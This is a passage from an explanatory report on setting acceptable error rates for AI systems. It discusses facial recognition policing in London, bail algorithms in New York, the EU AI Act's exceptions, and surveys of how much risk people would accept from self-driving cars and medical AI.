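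This can happen even if the software is unbiased. The laboratory's tests found no significant difference in false matches by race. But people who look like someone on the list are more likely to trigger false alerts, so if past policing has put many young Black men on the list, young Black men will get more of the false alerts.

### Crime records as a baseline

Crime records depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year. Police record 100 of them (10 per cent) in the district they patrol heavily and 50 (5 per cent) in the other. If they then send more officers and cameras to the first district and detect 15 per cent of offences there, its recorded total rises to 150. A limit on error that rose with recorded crime would now allow more error in that district, although the number of offences there had not changed.

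Records can also understate crime where people distrust the police and do not report it. Murder counts and victim surveys are better baselines because they depend less on patrols. The Met's hotspot scores give more weight to harmful offences, which probably helps, since police usually hear about a stabbing wherever it happens.

The same records are a weak test of whether a system works. The Met says crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 per cent during the pilot compared with the same months a year earlier, according to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*. But crime might have fallen anyway, or moved a few streets away. A comparison with similar town centres would be more informative. If the cameras did reduce crime, any rule that allowed them only where crime was high would be harder to apply, because nobody would know whether crime would stay low without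 them.

### Judges and an algorithm in New York

In court, researchers can compare an algorithm with the people who make the same decision. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges had to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date if released. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to make the same prediction from the defendant's record and current charge.

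Judges released about 74 per cent of defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released failed to appear. They also released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, using the algorithm could have cut missed appearances by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed appearances.

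| Per 1,000 defendants | Jailed | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 112 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 264 | 84 |
| Algorithm, same number of missed appearances | 153 | 112 |

A relative threshold with *k* = 1 allows both versions of the algorithm. A city worried about crime might choose the first, which does not reduce the number of people in jail, while the second would free 111 of them. Comparing the algorithm with judges cannot settle which version is better, because that depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come back to court.

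The main difficulty is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jailed people for good reasons that were missing from the data, such as threats made in the courtroom, the algorithm would underestimate the danger of releasing them. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing lenient and strict judges, since courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and used the algorithm to pick the riskiest for jail until the total matched the number a strict judge would jail. The algorithm's choices would have prevented more missed appearances than the strict judges' did. But this check works only for jailing more people. The estimate that the city could jail 41.9 per cent fewer relies more heavily on assumptions about defendants whom nobody released.

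Judges are also free to ignore an algorithm. From 2011 Kentucky required them to consider a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that releases increased only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. It also found that missed court appearances and crime before trial rose. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 per cent did better. A regulator should measure the judge and the algorithm together, as with the clinical tools in Kenya and Nigeria.

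### Can a community choose more error?

People who live with a lot of crime have a strong claim to decide what to do about it, because they suffer the robberies and the outsiders who would forbid the cameras don't. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argues that policing "will fail" unless it uses technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Many residents of a high-crime area are both scanned and protected, so for them the cameras are more like a vaccine, where the same person bears a small risk and gets the benefit.

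But a majority can more easily accept a risk for itself than on behalf of a minority, and its approval does not make a facial recognition match more accurate. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, set off a facial recognition alert near London Bridge in February 2024 because he looked like his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an alleged assault on Thompson. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson calls the practice "stop and search on steroids", according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

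The harm from a mistake can also go well beyond a few lost minutes. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail. She alleges that North Dakota police relied on a face match without other evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen such arrests in the United States in recent years.

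American courts are beginning to limit arrests based on AI alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongly jailed man sue a detective, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Under the Met's policy, too, an alert alone is not enough for an arrest, search or detention. Neither rule makes an exception for places with more crime.

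A defender of local standards could reply that even a fixed standard of evidence gives different results in different places. In the example, an alert is right 8 per cent of the time in one crowd and 47 per cent in another. If 1 person in 500 was wanted, it would be right 64 per cent of the time, enough to meet a more-likely-than-not standard. American law already lets an officer count a high-crime area as one reason for a brief stop, but not as a sufficient reason on its own. But an alert then counts as stronger evidence against an innocent man because more of the people around him are wanted. Requiring corroboration means police also need evidence about him in particular.

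The English courts have not decided whether the benefits of the cameras justify the errors. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy and lost in April 2026. They argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that they did not challenge its proportionality. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) thinks this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch has since asked the public to support an appeal.

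The ruling repeats an earlier court's view that scanning someone who is not on the list has a negligible effect on that person, and that the effect does not become more serious because many others are scanned. This differs from adding up expected harm, where a tiny harm to three million people can outweigh a large benefit to a few. By the same reasoning, a serious wrong to someone like Thompson is no less serious because thousands of others benefit.

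Written safeguards also work only if police forces follow them. According to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, the British data protection regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator found compliance inconsistent and warned that a false match can lead to wrongful arrest.

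### The EU's uniform rule and its exceptions

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Member states can set stricter rules or ban it entirely, but they cannot add exceptions.

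None of the exceptions depends on the local crime rate. A city with many robberies has no more freedom than a quiet one to scan crowds for shoplifters, but both may look for a murderer. Local conditions still matter somewhat, because authorities must consider how serious and how likely the harm would be without the system. The Met's policy is looser, since a hotspot watchlist can include people suspected of theft or immigration offences if those offences are common in the area.

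The EU's exceptions limit what police may use the cameras for, but they set no maximum error rate. A regulator could add one with a floor-plus-local rule. It might allow no more than one false alert per 100,000 passers-by anywhere, and require at least half of the alerts in each place to be right. The system in the table would fail the first part in every city, however much crime there was. The cameras at London's railway stations would pass the first part but fail the second. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 they had scanned 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones.

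## Surveys: how much risk people say they would accept

Somebody has to choose how much risk a rule allows, such as one false alert per 100,000 passers-by or 6 harms per million diagnoses. One way to choose is to ask the people who will live with the risk. Researchers have done this mostly for self-driving cars, and the best-known results date from before most people could ride in one.

### Four to five times as safe

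Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin and concluded that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. They inferred this ratio by comparing the answers of two groups. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, judged a series of risks from human-driven traffic, and the rest judged the same risks from self-driving traffic. One item described a risk of 1 person in 10,000 dying in crashes each year, and respondents answered on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept".

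Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, explain the method in full and repeat it in South Korea. They plotted the share of respondents who found each risk easy to accept or fully acceptable, fitted a curve, and read off the risk that half of respondents (or any other share) would accept. They then divided the figure for human drivers by the figure for self-driving cars to get the ratio. For deaths, it averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea.

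| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 85 | 188 |
| Level half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Level half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The ratios are similar, but the limits themselves do not rise with the danger of local roads. China's roads were more than twice as deadly as South Korea's, yet the Chinese respondents accepted less than a quarter of the risk from self-driving cars that the Korean respondents did. If the Chinese respondents had been applying a threshold relative to their own roads, they would have accepted more risk.

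The ratio is also easy to misread, because it compares the risk people said they would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they said they would accept from human drivers, not with the actual death rate from human driving. That death rate was 38 times the level that half of respondents would accept from self-driving cars in South Korea, and 376 times in China. It was also about 8 times the level that half would accept from human drivers in South Korea, and about 90 times in China. By these answers human driving is unacceptable too, but people continue to drive because they need to get to work.

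Interviewers found many of the respondents in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, so neither sample represents its country. Few people clearly grasp the difference between a risk of 1 in a million and one of 1 in 10 million, either. But another Korean study supports the rough size of the ratio. Researchers told 120 young people about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as another group found the risk of a human-driven taxi with average safety, though the self-driving taxi still frightened them more.

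For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. By Waymo's own figures, its cars are 2.9 times as safe as local drivers in Los Angeles, 3.5 times in Phoenix and at least 6 times in its other three cities. A regulator who required a ratio of 2.4 would admit the cars in all five cities, but one who required 4.0 would exclude them from Los Angeles and Phoenix.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

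A self-driving car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than their own driving to people who believe they drive much better than average. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced the demand for very safe self-driving cars partly to this better-than-average effect and partly to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person.

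In a survey of 1,745 Americans, the median respondent thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver. People who thought they were safer drivers wanted a safer car. Most drivers can have fewer crashes than average if a few bad drivers cause most of them, so a second survey asked 896 people what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 per cent, whereas accurate answers from a representative sample would have a median of about 50 per cent.

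If people demand more safety from self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving, correcting that belief should lower their demands. In a third study, half of the 1,925 participants were told about the better-than-average effect. On average, they then rated themselves safer than 61 per cent of drivers, compared with 73 per cent among the others. They also asked for less safety from human taxi drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. The better-than-average effect therefore predicts how much safety people want from these cars, but may not be the reason they want it.

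The meaning of an answer also depends heavily on the question's wording. An answer of 75 meant a car with 75 per cent fewer accidents than average in the first survey, but a car safer than 75 per cent of drivers in the second. The second standard could be much weaker, since Goodall estimates that even competent drivers have only about a third fewer crashes than average. The second survey's question also mixed the two measures, giving examples of cars that were 10 or 50 per cent safer and then asking what share of drivers the car had to be safer than.

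Someone who compares a robotaxi with how they imagine they drive is not using the local safety record as a baseline, and most people do not know that record. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92 per cent of a British sample underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the country's roads in 2023. The average guess was less than half the official figure.

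### Do people on dangerous roads accept more risk?

One large survey seems to suggest that people whose local roads are more dangerous would accept more risk from self-driving cars. *Public perceptions of autonomous vehicle safety* (Moody, Bailey and Zhao, 2020) analysed answers from 33,958 people in 51 countries. People in developing countries with more dangerous roads, especially for riders of two- and three-wheeled vehicles, expected self-driving cars to be safe enough for them to use sooner. People in richer countries with safer roads knew more about the cars but were more pessimistic about them.

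But predicting when something will happen doesn't show that a person accepts the risk. Someone may say "five years" because they expect engineers to work quickly or because they would settle for a less safe car, and only the second reason supports a relative threshold.

Polling on how people feel about the cars suggests the opposite. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) surveyed 125,911 people in 121 countries and found that 27 per cent would feel safe in a car without a human driver. The share was highest in Denmark (45 per cent), which has some of the world's safest roads. It was lowest in Indonesia (8.4 per cent), Zambia (11.2) and Gabon (11.3) (Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Majority of world’s population feel self-driving cars are unsafe*). Road danger does not explain the whole pattern, since the share in Afghanistan was 44 per cent. Among people who were very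 worried about crashes, 24 per cent would feel safe, compared with 30 per cent of those who were not worried (Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*).

The same poll found that general distrust of AI was highest in poorer countries. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, about 35 per cent of people in low-income countries expect AI to "mostly harm" their country over the next 20 years. The figure is 51 per cent in Eastern Africa and 13 per cent in Eastern Asia. This question covers jobs and discrimination as well as accidents, so the answers are weak evidence of what error rate people would accept from a diagnostic tool. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the distrust partly to companies and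 governments in rich countries making most of the decisions about AI, including what accuracy is good enough. If they are right, a lower error rate alone would not remove the distrust.

An Ipsos survey for the World Economic Forum found the opposite pattern, with much more optimism about AI in emerging economies than in rich ones (*Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds*, 2022). The two polls partly agree, because China is an emerging economy and lies in the World Risk Poll's most optimistic region. They also reach different people. Ipsos usually runs its international surveys online, while the World Risk Poll's interviewers speak to people in person or by phone, with at least 1,000 respondents per country in 2019 (Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance, 2020).

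An online sample can mislead badly in the poorest countries, where only 22 per cent of people had used the internet in the past month. Worldwide, people with internet access were about ten percentage points more likely to feel safe in a self-driving car than people with the same level of education but no access. Suppose that in a country with 22 per cent of people online, 30 per cent of those people would feel safe, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. An online survey would give a figure of 30 per cent, but the true figure for the whole population would be about 22 per cent.

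Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a representative American sample to test whether people who think their neighbours drive badly prefer AI drivers. Worry about local driving was associated with slightly better ratings of AI driving, but also with less enthusiasm for AI in general, which lowered those ratings. The two effects nearly cancelled out. The study measured neither crash rates nor how much risk people would accept.

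### Medical AI: less forgiveness for machines

In February 2022, a Copenhagen hospital had just started using software to find arthritis in knee X-rays, and the software made an error on the first patient. The radiology department then asked its staff what error rates they would accept from humans and from AI on these images. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that the 44 staff in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3 per cent from humans and 6.8 per cent from AI.

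That corresponds to a *k* of 0.6, but neither the software nor human readers had met the 6.8 per cent limit. The software had been wrong 13 per cent of the time in an earlier test, and human readers had differed from experts in 10 to 14 per cent of cases. Applying the limit would have excluded the software and left the work to people who did no better. The poll was informal, taken at a morning meeting, and the respondents included secretaries. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that AI need not meet a stricter standard than human readers if it performs reasonably well and supports short-staffed departments, which is an argument for considering local conditions.

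Clinicians in a larger survey also set a high standard for AI. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* found that 64 per cent wanted a system that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, and 80 per cent wanted this from a system that advises specialists on a diagnosis. More may have wanted it from the advisory system, even though a specialist is there to catch mistakes, because specialists have little use for advice from a system that is worse than they are. A screening tool, by contrast, may be used where there is no specialist.

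Patients can have a good reason to treat human and AI errors differently. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI system that did, mostly because they thought it human to err. Two pointed out that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while a software fault could cause the same error everywhere. A health ministry might reasonably want a margin of safety against such a fault, even if the average error rates are equal. But these women could count on a radiologist, so their answers do not show what a patient in Region H would accept if nobody else could read the scan.

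### The British workshops

Surveys record first reactions, but people may think differently once they know more. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with 84 people in all. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Participants discussed road statistics, questioned an expert and considered whether "careful and competent" driving, the standard in the British draft principles, was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles.

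Beforehand, 38 per cent said it was. Afterwards, 73 per cent did, and the share who were unsure fell from 45 to 17 per cent. Many participants had at first taken the phrase to mean average driving, which most of them rejected as too low a standard. Support grew when a graph showed them that the phrase meant better than average driving. The other information may also have contributed, and the participants were not a representative sample.

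Participants agreed on the phrase "careful and competent" but disagreed about what it required. Some thought the standard should match the top 5 per cent of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers already met it. Most of the drivers believed most people on the road were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. When the researchers described a crash, participants rarely excused it. They said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it.

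The participants did want evidence that the cars could handle local conditions. People in Norfolk wanted to know that the cars could cope with farm machinery, single-track lanes and the streets of Norwich. This resembles the draft's requirement for data from comparable places. Asked what they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety results, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

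### Should public acceptance set the threshold?

These answers matter in practice because robotaxis can't save lives if people refuse to ride in them. Like Kalra at RAND, Liu and colleagues warn that crashes could cause a public backlash, so the case for an early launch depends on a tolerance for crashes that people may not have.

But refusing to ride in a car is different from wanting to ban it. Most of the Americans who would not ride in a car that was 10 per cent safer than average may be happy for others to ride in one. And a cyclist may object to a car that its passengers like. A regulator needs the views of everyone on the road, but a survey of potential passengers measures demand for the service.

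Anyone who bases a threshold on acceptance must also decide how many people have to accept it. On the curves from China and South Korea, a limit that 80 per cent of respondents accept is much stricter than one that 30 per cent accept, and the survey cannot show which share is enough. Liu and colleagues call the choice "a political matter" and do not intend their figures for immediate use in regulation.

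Some stated preferences could also lead to more deaths if regulators followed them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose a vaccine that fails 2 per cent of the time over one that fails 1 per cent of the time but has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. That choice may be sensible where the disease is rare, but it leads to more harm wherever more than 1 in 100 unprotected people would suffer the same injury from the disease. The same preference can therefore be harmless in one country and deadly in another, as with RotaShield.

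None of these surveys asked people whether the limit should depend on the local record, but a health ministry could test this with an experiment. It could describe the system that causes 8 harms per million cases to all respondents, tell a random half that local clinicians cause 20 and the other half that they cause 5, and ask whether hospitals should use the system. If acceptance was much higher in the first group, people would be applying something like a relative threshold, whereas equal acceptance would mean they were judging the 8 by itself. Interviewers would need to visit villages without a clinic or an internet connection, because people there have the most to gain from the system and are the least likely to appear in an online survey.
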